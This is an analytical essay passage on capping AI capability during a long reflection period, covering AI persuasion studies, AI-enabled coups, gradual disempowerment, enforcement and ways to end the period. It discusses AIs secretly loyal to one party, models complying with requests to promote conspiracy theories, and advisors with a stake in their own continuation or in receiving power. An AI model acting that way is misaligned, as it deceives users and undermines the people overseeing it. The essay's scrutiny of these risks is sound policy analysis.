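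Arguing for the truth had some advantages. When the AI argued against the theory, 16 percent of people changed their view by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. In a later experiment with newer models, hearing the case against a theory made people much less willing to post in support of it on social media. Hearing the case in favour had a much smaller effect on what they were willing to post, perhaps because people worry more about being wrong in public.

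People were poor at noticing falsehoods. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. Methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling a different model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason the methods worked.

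Rival advisors could help by catching what readers miss. After the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told people that it had misled them and used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. That is very encouraging, but the correction came immediately and everyone received it. In a real deliberation, a rival would have to find out what the original advisor had said in private, then persuade that advisor's user to listen.

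Rival advisors may also differ in accuracy. In a commentary on the voter experiments quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because models have more knowledge of some things than others. Giving both sides of a debate equal time wouldn't make it fair if one side's advisor made more mistakes than the other's.

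### Partisan advisors

The extremely partisan advisors that MacAskill worries about wouldn't need superhuman ability. They would only have to keep giving their users decent arguments for one side, and chatbots have been able to do that for years.

The voter experiments give his worry some support. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that chatbots strengthened the views of people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate, though they had a larger effect on opponents. But the researchers decided which side each chatbot took. People who choose their own advisors might never hear from one that disagrees with them, in which case the larger effect on opponents would hardly matter.

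Arguing may harden opinions too. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people defended a side the researchers had assigned them, and all but one group ended up closer to that side. The exception was the group that debated GPT-4 when it had personal data about them. An advisor that spent every evening helping its user rehearse one case might also harden the user's opinion, even if it never said anything false.

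A cap would do little to stop advisors from manipulating people, and Plan A might make manipulation easier. If companies publish how they train expert-level AI, any political party or church could train an advisor for its members. Their opponents could do the same, but each group might listen only to its own advisor. MacAskill lists preventing partisan advisors among the easier improvements that wouldn't require slowing AI down.

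### Slow changes in values

An advisor could also change what people care about without trying to persuade them. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes how this might happen in medicine. A search engine ranks sources and leaves the user to compare them, but a chatbot merges them into one account, settles their disagreements, adapts the explanation to the user and suggests what to do next. Users can't easily see what it left out, and other people can't either, because every conversation is private and different.

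A moral advisor would do the same with ethics. Suppose it explained every dilemma by comparing costs and benefits, because that gave clear answers. After ten years, its users might find it odd to ask whether an action broke a promise or showed disrespect. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if each answer was reasonable. One participant in Dai and MacAskill's discussion described the danger as properly aligned AI that unintentionally corrupts human values.

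Nobody has run an experiment long enough to test this. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points, the amount that remained months after the 2026 contest, and the shifts added up, monthly conversations would move someone by about 23 points in a year. The true figure could be much lower, because the effects may keep fading and people may get used to the advisor's arguments.

In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and people complied less after they seemed to have caught it arguing for one. This suggests people learn to ignore an advisor that often misleads them, at least when they know some of the answers. An advisor that is nearly always right but slightly biased might keep its influence much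 longer.

It also isn't clear who would be most at risk. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. A reflection period would probably produce more people of both kinds. Trust in AI rose after the conversations, slightly more among people the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one.

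A longer period would make this problem worse. Most people would bring fairly settled values to their advisors if the period lasted five years, but over fifty years a generation would grow up with advisors. Even if the cap held the whole time, humanity might reach a conclusion that it would have rejected at the start.

If people changed their views after consulting AI advisors, that wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since deliberation is meant to allow it. A better test is whether they would still accept the change after learning how it came about and hearing the best case against it. One way to check is to have some groups deliberate without AI and others with advisors from different developers. If only the users of one advisor came to favour superintelligence, that would be a reason to examine that advisor closely.

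### Safeguards that don't depend on a cap

Several measures could reduce manipulation whether or not governments limited how capable advisors were.

- **Shorter, slower messages.** Holding AI to human length and pace removed its lead over the best human persuaders. An assembly could set such limits for its own sessions easily, though people might use other advisors at home.
- **A duty to be accurate.** When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. It remained about as good at arguing against them. In some conversations, it began to gather facts for the theory and ended up arguing against it.
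- **Training models to refuse.** GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote a conspiracy theory, and people who talked to it believed the theory less afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.
- **Tests for manipulation.** *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that earlier experiments hadn't tracked how often models resort to manipulative tactics. Inspectors would need to know this as well as how well the tactics work. They could also check whether a company had trained its advisor to be persuasive.
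- **Time between advice and decision.** If a vote came six months after the last conversation with an advisor, much of the effect would probably have worn off. So would some of the effect of good advice, unless people had written down their reasons.

Accuracy rules don't stop an AI from misleading people with true statements. Even when told to be truthful, GPT-4o still increased belief in conspiracy theories somewhat by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately might find nothing wrong.

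Labels would probably help even less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. In the voter experiments, the AI persuaded people even though they knew it would try to.

The cap may matter most for keeping these safeguards useful. The limit on length and pace produced a tie because the AI's arguments were about as good as a champion debater's. A superintelligence might find an argument that a particular person couldn't resist and fit it into fifty words, and nobody could safely test for this beforehand. With advisors at human level, researchers can at least test a safeguard on volunteers, correct any false beliefs afterwards, and expect the result to hold for the advisors that people will use.

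## Would the cap keep power from concentrating?

A group with far better AI than everyone else might be able to take power without persuading anyone. It could plan further ahead than its rivals, break into their computers and build weapons they couldn't counter. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this human takeover and list it among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion. Supporters of the cap hope to prevent it by making sure nobody has such an AI during the reflection period.

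### What the cap does to a lead

A small lead in AI could become a very large one. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan puts America's lead over China at about eight months, which doesn't let one country dominate the other today. But if AI made research ten times faster, eight months would bring almost seven years of progress at the old pace. Under a cap, the leader would have to stop at the ceiling, and others could catch up.

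Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator, because nobody wins a domestic political struggle by threatening to bomb their own cities. He thinks superintelligence would be extremely effective in such struggles. Under a cap, expert-level AI would still help a would-be dictator, but courts, newspapers and opposition parties could have equally good AIs.

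Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that a cap would spread the technology. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his comparison of the idea to calling rent control a housing-supply policy. He has a point, because a cap stops the leader from advancing but doesn't give followers the leader's methods or chips.

Chips would matter more under a cap. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, acknowledges that power comes from having the most AIs as well as the best ones, but predicts that whoever has the best AIs will also end up with a very large number of them. But once a cap makes everyone's AIs equally good, the main advantage left is having more of them. A company with 40 percent of the world's chips could run ten times as many expert AI workers as a company with 4 percent.

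### Could someone seize power with human-level AI?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Anyone who tries this now needs many people's cooperation. In August 1991, the plotters who detained Mikhail Gorbachev failed within three days, partly because soldiers wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A leader with enough AIs might be able to seize power without soldiers' help.

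One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. This doesn't require superhuman ability, since human soldiers, police and officials have carried out every coup so far. It requires many obedient workers, and a cap on AI ability doesn't limit how many AIs there are or whom they obey. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people. Giving every American a full-time watcher would take about 340 million people, or 3.4 million AIs working a hundred times as fast, and Plan A's AIs could number a billion. The scenario also allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032, about sixty times the number of people on active duty in its armed forces. Most of those robots would be building things, but a leader who redirected even a few percent of them would have a larger force than the army.

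Someone could also train AIs to appear to serve everyone while secretly serving one person or company. Human spies have hidden their loyalties for decades, so AI probably wouldn't need to be superhuman to do the same. The cap would help somewhat, because inspectors are more likely to catch an AI that is no cleverer than they are. It could also slow the spread of a hidden loyalty, which an AI might pass on when it helps train its successors. But if progress stopped at the cap, a compromised model might stay in use for years.

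The cap would help most against exclusive access, where a few people have AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design that nobody else can match. If everyone's AI is at the same level, no one has this advantage. But a company's leaders could still keep a version of their model that obeyed any order, while the public version refused to help plan a coup, and the two would score the same on a test of ability.

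Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AIs to obey the law instead of a particular leader, checking them for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most powerful systems. None of these measures requires a cap, and a cap wouldn't remove the need for most of them.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors explain how in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument is roughly this:

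1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas.
2. AI can take over these roles one at a time, because it is cheaper or better.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to them, and votes and consumer choices lose some of the force behind them.
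4. The losses reinforce each other. A government that gets its money from AI companies, for example, may write laws that suit those companies and speed up the replacement of workers.

These steps require only AI good enough to replace people, not superhuman AI or a conspiracy. Plan A's ceiling would let AI match the best expert in every profession. The lower ceiling suggested earlier, at about the 90th percentile of skilled adults, would make little difference, because an AI at that level would still outperform nine in ten people in a given job.

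Plan A's own figures suggest how far this could go. The share of Americans in work falls from 62 percent in 2027 to about 8 percent in 2036–37, while the economy grows by more than 80 percent a year. At 85 percent a year, it would be forty times larger after six years. Pay now makes up about 60 percent of American national income. Suppose the remaining workers earned three times as much as workers do today. Their share of national income would be

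0.60 × (8/62) × 3 / 40 ≈ 0.6 percent

A general strike would then cost the country less than 1 percent of its income, if the loss were proportional to pay. A strike by a few essential workers can do damage far out of proportion to their pay, but only if nobody can replace them. Under Plan A, an AI could do their work.

The relationship between citizens and government would also change. Governments now depend on people's taxes, but in the scenario, sales of computing and robot permits fund the citizens' dividend. At $1 million for each of roughly 270 million adults, the dividend would cost about $270 trillion in 2035, almost nine times the size of the American economy in 2025. In several oil-rich monarchies, governments that rely on export revenue give citizens generous benefits but little say in government. Norway is a more hopeful example, but it was already a firmly established democracy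 when it found oil.

Many people doubt the growth figures. Krier doesn't expect even 50 percent growth in 2032 and thinks the plan's economic model moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that can legally and reliably replace workers. The reviewer who largely endorses Plan A guesses 30 to 60 percent a year. Experts in a March 2026 survey forecast only about 4 percent, even if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. If jobs still fell to 8 percent but growth was 30 percent a year, then by the calculation above workers would get about 5 percent of national income, which is much more than 0.6 percent but still a small fraction of their current share.

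Plan A expresses the hope that slower progress would give people time to "wake up to what's happening before they lose their leverage". But employment falls to 8 percent only a year or two after AI reaches the ceiling, so people would spend most of the reflection period with much of their leverage already gone.

Whether power concentrates depends more on how people use AI than on exactly where the cap is set. A freeze on chips would suit a reflection period that used AI mainly for advice. It would also save many jobs, because companies wouldn't have enough AIs and robots to replace everyone.

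### The measures Plan A adds

Plan A doesn't rely on the ceiling alone to spread power. Kokotajlo expects others to catch up because of two separate policies, under which governments slow progress down and companies publish their research.

*AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes publishing records of AI research through a database inside the research data centre. Anyone could ask to see the records, but the centre's outgoing bandwidth would be limited, so people would bid for it at auction. Whatever left the building would also go into a free public archive. Members of the public could buy computing time in the centre and run experiments with the same access as a company's own researchers. The finished models would stay secret to prevent theft.

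Followers would still lack some of what the leaders know. The supplement's very rough guess is that about 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak under this system, compared with 14 percent if researchers lived and worked inside sealed sites. Large collections of training data are harder to copy than a new model design. Krier objects that companies forced to publish will have less reason to invent anything. The plan accepts this and treats it as an advantage, because slow progress in algorithms is one of its goals.

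Publication is also the plan's main defence against hidden loyalties. If a company trained its AI to favour someone, the records might show it, and the American and Chinese governments would have to collude to hide the records. According to the supplement, this would almost completely end the threat. However, one of the plan's authors conceded in the discussion of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that most training data would stay in a part of the database that no person can read. Only AIs could check it, and they might have hidden loyalties too. One reader would rather inspect the finished model than its code and data, because researchers have better tools for studying models.

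| Benefit | What provides it in Plan A | What the cap contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI far better than everyone else's | The cap, if everyone obeys it | Nearly all of it |
| Other companies and countries catch up | Published algorithms, and access to chips | Time |
| People can find out whom an AI really serves | Published training records | Time to check, and AIs less able to hide it |
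| Citizens can turn to a rival or foreign advisor | Many firms in many countries | Rivals of similar quality |
| People without jobs have an income | The citizens' dividend | Nothing |

Without these measures, a cap could leave one company with secret methods, most of the chips and a permanent position at the capped level. The measures wouldn't be enough on their own either, because even if everyone knew the same algorithms, the company with the most chips could be the first to use those algorithms and leave the others behind in an intelligence explosion.

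The dividend spreads money much more than it spreads control. A footnote in the scenario, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, says average wealth grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s, which presumably means 200-fold. People with that much money could pay for lawyers, newspapers and AIs of their own. But a government that pays nearly everyone's income can threaten to stop, and payments abroad average less than a hundredth of the American amount. Giving citizens legal ownership of the permits, instead of a payment that each new government could cut, would make the money a little safer.

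MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. They don't make this depend on a cap, so governments could begin before agreeing on one.

### The power to enforce the cap

Whoever enforces a cap has to see what AI is doing and be able to stop it. Krier thinks Plan A would give governments tools of repression, such as taps on data centre networks and the ability to shut down most training. In his view, the worst abuses of the past came more often from states than from companies, so moving power from companies to states is no solution.

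Plan A replies that the American government can already do most of this. It can look inside data centres, use the Defense Production Act to direct a company, or block a model's release with export controls. Plan A says the taps would spread power by showing the public and other countries what only one government can see now. That is a good defence of publishing research records, which let citizens watch AI companies. But the same taps can also carry ordinary users' requests, and governments could use those records to watch citizens. One author later accepted that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

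Plan A would offer little privacy. Its critic reports that 100,000 chips (measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents) could serve customers without keeping any record of their conversations. Another 100 million would offer that privacy only some of the time, and 100 billion wouldn't offer it at all. About one chip in a million would therefore be fully private, and those chips could run only AIs behind the frontier. If people planned their businesses, marriages and election campaigns with AI, a government with access to the other chips would know more about its citizens than any government in history. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with much more private use.

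Governments might not choose the more private version, though. A commenter on the critic's essay argued that every plan for managing AI without concentrating power has a version that differs only in giving power to the people carrying it out, who would always have a reason to prefer it. His example is Plan A without the privacy rules. He thinks only an alert public could stop them, and he is very pessimistic about that. In his view, only Plan S can avoid the problem, but a ban on AI research would need intrusive surveillance too.

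Enforcers could also exempt themselves from the cap. A secret AI slightly above the cap would be worth more to a government if all its rivals were held below it. The government might not see this as cheating, since it could say that inspectors needed a stronger AI to catch violators. The enforcer would then have exclusive access to stronger AI, which is the danger the cap is best at preventing.

Plan A guards against concentrated power mainly by having several enforcers and letting the public read the research records. But the critic points out that the countries settle disputes by bargaining power. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. Smaller countries would probably have little influence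 over such decisions.

Governments might also take over the companies. A reader of the launch post asks why a government would leave superintelligence in private hands if it believed the technology was possible and as dangerous as the plan assumes, especially when voters dislike AI companies. Plan A keeps the companies private. If a future president nationalised them, the government would own them all, even if they kept their separate brands.

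### The power to supply the advice

A supplier of AI advisors could influence the deliberation without giving any orders, by training its advisor to mention one option first, to look up certain facts and not others, or to help one side a little less well. *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that nothing now prevents companies from giving their AIs hidden agendas, and that xAI and Google appear to have done so on occasion. It adds that governments could quietly order companies to do the same.

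The influence needn't be large. Suppose 49 percent of voters want to permit superintelligence and one company advises half of all voters. If its advisor persuades one in twenty of the opponents it talks to, support rises by about 1.3 points, to just over 50 percent. Existing models can shift opinions by that much, and those voters would have no reason to think something was wrong.

Having many AI suppliers would help, and the supplement suggests that citizens whose government feeds them propaganda might turn to AIs from abroad. But people often don't switch even when it's easy. Google handled about nine in ten web searches for more than a decade, although anyone could try a rival in seconds. A government could also block foreign AIs, as many already block foreign websites.

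Plan A would put a heavy tax on AI persuasion, which Krier considers absurd. Plan A also expresses dissatisfaction with the tax and asks for a better idea. It would be hard to tax persuasion without also taxing good advice, since an advisor that corrects someone's mistake has persuaded them too.

### One advisor for everyone, or one each?

A single public advisor would give whoever trained it enormous influence. Private advisors from competing suppliers would spread that influence, but they might work badly together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared similar arrangements in 77 simulated situations where people had to share something scarce. In some runs, one AI agent served everyone, while in others each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

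The table shows Claude Opus 5's results. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who lost that slot. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

| What people shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with better procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI computing jobs | 64% | 30% | Better than the shared agent in groups of four and eight |
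| A queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In group food orders and travel bookings, the shared agent also fulfilled a user's explicit request about twice as often as the private agents. The private agents often finalised an order before reading a message that would have changed it. In more than half of the runs with Claude, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person, although only another AI judged this. Larger groups had a different problem with the computing budget, in that a smaller share of their agents took any action. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82 percent in groups of four to 25 percent in groups of sixteen.

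Fairly simple changes made up for much of this. Telling the agents which software changes mattered most and which one to drop was enough to close the gap in the queue, even without a leader. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent improved results at every group size, even when the lead could only give advice. Paliskara and colleagues tested these fixes in the same situations that had revealed the problems, so the fixes might work less well elsewhere.

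The study is a good reason to give private advisors common procedures, such as reading all the objections before anyone finalises a statement. But it doesn't show that one shared advisor would help people reach wiser conclusions. It tested agents that carried out tasks, and the researchers could calculate the best result because they had decided what each task was worth, which nobody can do for a decision about superintelligence.

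It also couldn't measure the danger of a biased supplier, because nobody had trained the shared agent to favour any of its users. That agent did well largely because it saw all the requests and decided which mattered most. In a real deliberation, the supplier of a shared advisor could influence how it ranked people's concerns. The results with an advisory lead suggest that a citizens' assembly with rival advisors could also have an AI help organise the discussion, as long as the members set the priorities and the AI had no power to decide anything.

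## How long should the period last, and what would end it?

The proposed lengths range from about five years in Plan A to centuries in Ord's proposal. Governments choosing between them need some idea of how much an extra year would help. MacAskill and Wei Dai argued about this online. Both favour slowing AI down, but they disagree about how much more a long delay would help than a short one.

### The value of extra time

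MacAskill considered an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, and asked what people would gain by stretching it out. He thinks the benefit grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. If V is the benefit, t the length in years and a a constant, then at best

V(t) = a × ln t

If the value of a delay grows with the logarithm of its length, each doubling adds the same value, so adding six months to a six-month delay is worth as much as adding ten years to a ten-year delay. MacAskill concludes that people should concentrate on the short delay, which is far easier to get.

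He suspects the real benefits level off even faster. In research, early effort usually achieves the most, and more work on a problem adds nothing once it is fully solved. A fairly short pause might also be enough to keep people from being taken by surprise and to help society reach a good intermediate state.

The logarithm has some support when people have no idea how hard a problem is. If they think it equally likely to take one to two years, two to four, four to eight, and so on, each doubling of the time adds the same chance of solving it.

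Dai started from a different standard, which was whether the risks are reduced to an acceptable level. He thinks some of them probably can't be without a pause of several decades, and says this doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. But he also gives three reasons why later years might be worth more than MacAskill allows.

One is that a near-best future may require people to solve several problems, and failing at any of them could lose most of the value. Dai illustrated this with a formula for the chance of solving one problem, where x can stand for years of delay:

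f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four such problems with independent outcomes, the chance of solving them all is f(x)⁴, where f(x) is the chance of solving one.

| Years | One problem solved | All four solved | Added by the last ten years (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | – |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
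| 30 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The second decade adds half as much as the first for one problem, but slightly more than the first for all four together. The upper limit MacAskill mentions eventually flattens the curve, but the curve can still get steeper for the first ten years. With eight problems it would get steeper for twenty years, and with sixteen for thirty.

Dai's second reason is that people could use the time to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation of smarter people would speed up the work. If the enhancement were done before birth, a five-year pause would be far too short, because the first children would be only about four when it ended.

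His remaining reason is that humanity might reach a threshold of good judgement. If people needed 30 years to become wise enough to make a nearly ideal decision about AI, stopping after 29 would waste much of the effort, and the last year would be enormously valuable. But nobody knows where such a threshold lies, so the value of reaching it is spread over many possible years.

### Which assumptions decide it?

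The four-problem example assumes that a good future requires solving all four problems, and that each must be solved separately. If solving three of the four would make the future three quarters as good, or if a single advance such as reliably honest AI would solve them all, extra time has the same diminishing value as it does for one problem. MacAskill's hope for a good halfway state fits these alternatives better, because people who reached it could keep working on whatever they hadn't solved.

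The speed of progress matters even more. In Dai's formula, extending the period from six months to a year adds only about 1 percentage point to the chance of solving all four problems, while extending it from ten years to twenty adds 27. Even for a single problem, the second extension adds nearly eight times as much as the first, because the formula assumes that progress takes decades.

Now suppose AI advisors made the work ten times faster, so that the chance of failure halved every year. Going from six months to a year would raise the chance of solving all four problems by 14 percentage points, while going from ten years to twenty would raise it by only 0.2. MacAskill would then be right to concentrate on the first year.

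Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up work on these problems. Dai thinks it might, but he doubts that people could tell real progress from persuasive writing. If they can't, they might wrongly conclude after a few years that they had solved all four problems.

Alignment may also take longer than a short pause allows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Plan A co-author Lifland replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

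None of these curves includes the harms and risks of waiting. People would die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and every year would bring some chance of a disaster that ruined the effort, such as a breakdown of the cap. In Dai's four-problem example, the best time to stop is when the risk from another year would lower the chance of success by more than the extra reflection would raise it. That would be after about 17 years if the yearly chance of ruin were 5 percent, about 38 years at 1 percent, and about 71 years at 0.1 percent.

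Dai chose his formula only as an illustration, so these numbers are not suitable for a treaty. But they help explain why Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe before it began to reflect, since a period of centuries makes sense only if waiting is extremely safe.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would lead to conformity and central control. Only a very powerful authority could stop every country and company from making irreversible choices. If everyone took part in one long conversation, under pressure to reach a shared conclusion, unusual views might disappear. The authority might also become reluctant to declare the reflection finished, since it would then lose its purpose.

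Ord wanted to postpone only irreversible choices, and a cap on AI would postpone even fewer. Countries could still experiment with their own laws, religions and economies. This eases concerns about conformity more than concerns about government control, because enforcing the cap might require governments to monitor data centres and scientists closely.

Supporters can also point out that a single company or government that won a race to superintelligence might gain more control over the world than any treaty organisation would have. Hanson's objection is stronger if many rivals would get superintelligence at about the same time, since competition between them might preserve variety.

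A shorter period would give both problems less time to develop. This is a reason to prefer a few years to a few centuries, and it has to be weighed against Dai's reasons for waiting longer.

Conformity could also arise without any central authority. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post expects that at least one of the world's billions of believers will tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful to their religion. Others might copy them, partly to show their own loyalty. A general advisor at human level might do this well enough to make people less open to new ideas during the reflection period, which would work against its purpose.

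Another commenter thought that even dogmatic communities would probably change within a few hundred years, as they have in the past. This is somewhat reassuring, but past communities didn't have AI assistants that could work constantly to keep their members in line. The same commenter suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who have no idea what they are giving up. Governments could apply this rule to AI advisors without restricting what people believe.

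### Ways to end the period

One campaigner for an indefinite pause thinks people can start it without first agreeing on what would end it. He compares AI to a house fire. The family should put out the fire, then find out what caused it, and only then decide whether to use the stove again. He would use the pause for social reforms, such as better ways of making collective decisions and a right to appeal to a human.

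Leaving the conditions for ending the cap undecided makes sense in an emergency, but governments would find it easier to agree on a fair procedure before they knew who would benefit. Once a cap is in place, a company whose model is already at the ceiling may want to keep it because no competitor can build anything better, while a company with a promising new method will want to lift it.

| What ends the period | Who decides | Is "never" a real option? | How the advisors come into it |
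|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Treaty negotiators, at the start | Only if the limits continue by default | They may advise on renewal |
| A safety test | Regulators and their testers | Yes, while every design fails | They may help to write and run the test |
| Rising thresholds | Companies, or governments if they take over the task | In principle | They may help to produce the evidence for each rise |
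| A handover to trusted AI | Governments at first, then the AIs | People can refuse only before the handover | They may receive the power |
| A vote | Voters or their representatives | Yes, until a later vote | They may advise the voters |

**A fixed date** is simple, and nobody can move it by disputing test results. But negotiators would have to choose it when they knew least about how long the work would take. The date also matters less than what happens if it arrives and countries can't agree on what to do next. If the limits then expire, any large country can end the cap by refusing to renew it, whereas if they continue, humanity can keep refusing to build superintelligence.

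The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a date can lead to a permanent limit. It took effect in 1970 and required its members to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995, they extended it indefinitely.

A known expiry date would also let companies prepare to race as soon as the ban ended. One commenter on Plan S would therefore reduce the number of chips and chip factories during the ban, so that progress resumed slowly afterward. The stock of hidden chips might also shrink over time as chips wore out, owners sold them to buy-back schemes, and people who felt guilty reported them. A long ban might then end more safely than a short one.

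**A safety test** would make the end date depend on progress in the research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to assess risk, and the ability to hold AI back. Ending the period with a test requires all three. Researchers have to find a safe design, testers have to recognise that it is safe, and governments have to keep the cap in place if a design fails the test.

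The people in charge might still approve a design they should reject. One critic of Plan A notes that in the disasters Plan A describes, the monitoring usually works but the people responsible explain the warnings away. Some regulators defer too much to companies, and some officials underestimate risks because they want their own project to succeed.

OpenAI has already had to judge when to stop and restart. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company's 2026 slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The reasons were the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. In August, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed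 such thresholds. Slowing down was a real commitment, but a company that can choose and remove its own testers isn't a reliable judge of when to resume.

A safety test also can't settle on its own whether the period should end. A superintelligence could be perfectly safe and still take away most of what people find worthwhile in their lives. If passing the test automatically lifts the cap, humanity never gets to decide whether it wants superintelligence.

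**Rising thresholds** would end the cap gradually. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats it as imperative to keep building smarter AI, but calls for limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safeguards improved and human abilities grew. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

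Raising the cap in steps could let people learn from each step before taking the next. The danger is that every step might look small, and nobody would ever ask voters about the total increase. The cap would also depend on what counts as "human abilities". If they include what people can do with AI's help, each new model would raise them and so justify a higher cap for the next one.

OpenAI has become more open to never building superintelligence. Its earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that stopping the development of general AI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, now write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. That allows for never building it if the alternative is losing control, but not if people simply prefer a world without it. OpenAI's *AI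 policy window* similarly says that nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human help "unless and until it can be done safely".

Plan A ends in 2040 with **a handover to trusted AI**. It doesn't treat a permanent cap as likely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its view that people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it.

The handover could come before superintelligence. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a minimum capability level at which people might, by default, hand over to AIs they had made sure were aligned. Those AIs would have to be able to automate both AI research and the remaining safety work. Expert-level AIs might be able to do this, so a handover could happen while the cap was still in force, and the AIs would then decide whether to lift it.

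AIs trusted with this would have to meet a high standard. One contributor to the discussion of *The checklist*, an essay on making AI safe, wants them to be philosophically competent and to make a real effort on questions whose answers are almost impossible to check. That requires more than ensuring they don't plot against people, although the contributor expects that to be the hardest part.

An essay from Forethought argues that people have little to fear from the conclusions of AIs that reflect well on ethics. If some things are objectively valuable, then on most views people should pursue them, even when they would prefer something else. If nothing is objectively valuable, the AIs will produce an improved version of human values.

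That argument is about which future is best, not who has the right to choose it. Someone could agree with every conclusion the AIs reached and still object that nobody had consulted them. The argument also works only if people can recognise an AI that reflects well, which Dai doubts. Altman opposes surrendering decisions to advanced AI at all, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026).

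**A vote** would be the most direct way to find out what people want. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI, but admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design the process. One vote per country would give Iceland as much say as India, while one vote per person would let a few large countries decide for everyone else.

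The two answers are also unequal, because people can reconsider a "no" but probably not a "yes". Suppose a vote takes place every ten years and each has a 10 percent chance of approving superintelligence. The chance that at least one of the first ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

Requiring two successful votes in a row would reduce this to about 8 percent. Real votes aren't independent, because opinion changes slowly, but the calculation shows why a single simple majority is a weak safeguard for an irreversible choice.

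A combination of rules seems better than any one rule. The treaty could set review dates and keep the limits in place by default. At each review, voters would consider superintelligence only if independent testers had found a safe design, and approval would take two votes several years apart. A permanent ban would still depend on future generations continuing to agree and being able to restrain anyone who didn't. Plan A would make restraint harder by publishing research, because nobody can take back a published algorithm.

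### Would the advisors have a stake?

During the period, people would ask AI advisors whether to build stronger AI, and the advisors might not be neutral. An advisor with a goal of staying in operation might oppose superintelligence because it could make the advisor obsolete. One that expected to help design its successor might favour superintelligence as a way to pass on its goals. If the plan were to hand power to AI systems, an advisor that supported the plan might be recommending that it receive power itself.

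These interests point in different directions, so people couldn't correct for them by assuming AI always exaggerates the case for more AI. Even an advisor with no such interests could favour one answer because its developer rewarded that answer in training, and a company that hoped to sell superintelligence would have an obvious reason to do so.

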